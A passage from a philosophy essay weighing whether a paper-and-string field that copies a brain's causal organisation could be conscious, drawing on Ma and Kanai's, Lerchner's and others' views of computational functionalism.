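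Such a law would be hard to test. Experiments on the slips can show which descriptions of the field are accurate, but if several are, they can't show which of those is relevant to pain. Ma and Kanai hope to compare theories of consciousness by their predictions about the brains of people, who can report what they experience. The field's reports would be weaker evidence, because its builder designed it to give the same reports a person would.

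### What happens if the argument is applied to brains

Brains also vary continuously, and neuroscientists also divide them into parts and states. When neuroscientists say that a neuron fires, they treat many slightly different voltage changes as one kind of event. Lerchner accepts this, and says that treating a neuron's firing as a symbol requires a mapmaker too. He avoids the conclusion that pain exists only for an observer by denying that pain is computational. In his view, it comes directly from certain thermodynamic and metabolic organisation.

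But metabolism also depends on grouping different physical conditions together. No two glucose molecules are ever in exactly the same condition, and a cell is a large, changing collection of molecules with a fuzzy edge. If such grouping always required an agent with experiences, metabolic organisation would too. Consciousness would then presuppose consciousness, which is what Lerchner accuses functionalists of implying.

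He answers that an organism doesn't choose how to divide up its surroundings, because the constraints of its own metabolism filter them into distinct states. That seems reasonable for a cell that takes in one molecule and keeps out another. But it means that a physical system can group conditions together without anyone interpreting it, and the catch does this too.

Bishop and Nasuto could point out that a cell maintains itself and its own boundary, so some states are good for it and others bad, whereas nothing is good or bad for a catch, and the builder decides where the field ends. These differences are real, but a critic who relies on them has switched from objecting that the field's computing depends on an observer to Seth's objection that the field doesn't maintain itself. The self-repairing field would meet much of that objection while running the same computation.

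### Keeping the organisation and dropping the software

The name "computational functionalism" seems fair for Ma and Kanai's view as long as "computation" means a pattern of causes that different materials can share. They say that readers who reserve the word for symbols that somebody interprets may regard the view as related to computational functionalism but distinct from it. Perhaps functionalists should speak of causal organisation instead of computation. Meeting Ma and Kanai's two criteria isn't enough for consciousness, however. They mention further conditions that might matter, such as making information available throughout the system and having a model of oneself, but leave the defence of these conditions to theories of consciousness.

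This version of functionalism is incompatible with the popular idea that running the right software is always enough for consciousness. When an ordinary computer simulates a brain, the numbers for two neurons may be stored in different parts of the memory and affect each other only when a processor fetches them. The computer might still realise the brain's organisation at some level of description, but somebody would have to show that it did. Lerchner compares such programs to a simulation of photosynthesis, which makes no glucose. Ma and Kanai reply that nobody yet knows whether consciousness needs particular chemicals as glucose does. They leave open whether digital machines can have the right organisation.

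The field qualifies more easily than the computer, since each slip pulls directly on its neighbours. The guarded field is a harder case, because unused devices stand ready to correct any slip that departs from a recording. Ma and Kanai say that a system fails their second criterion if external clamping prevents it from responding to interventions. This seems to imply that the guards would disqualify the field even if they never touched a slip, the sort of result Maudlin found incredible. A functionalist could again set the guards aside, like the foam around a glass, but would then be treating them as part of the field's surroundings and would have to justify drawing the boundary there.

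Falling back on causal organisation therefore answers the charge that the field's organisation exists only for an observer, although it leaves open which level of organisation matters to consciousness. It also makes the field harder to dismiss. A functionalist who cares only about software might hope to find some technical reason why a network of paper and string doesn't really run the brain's program. Such a reason wouldn't help a functionalist who thinks causal organisation is enough for consciousness, because the builder copied the brain's causal organisation from the start.
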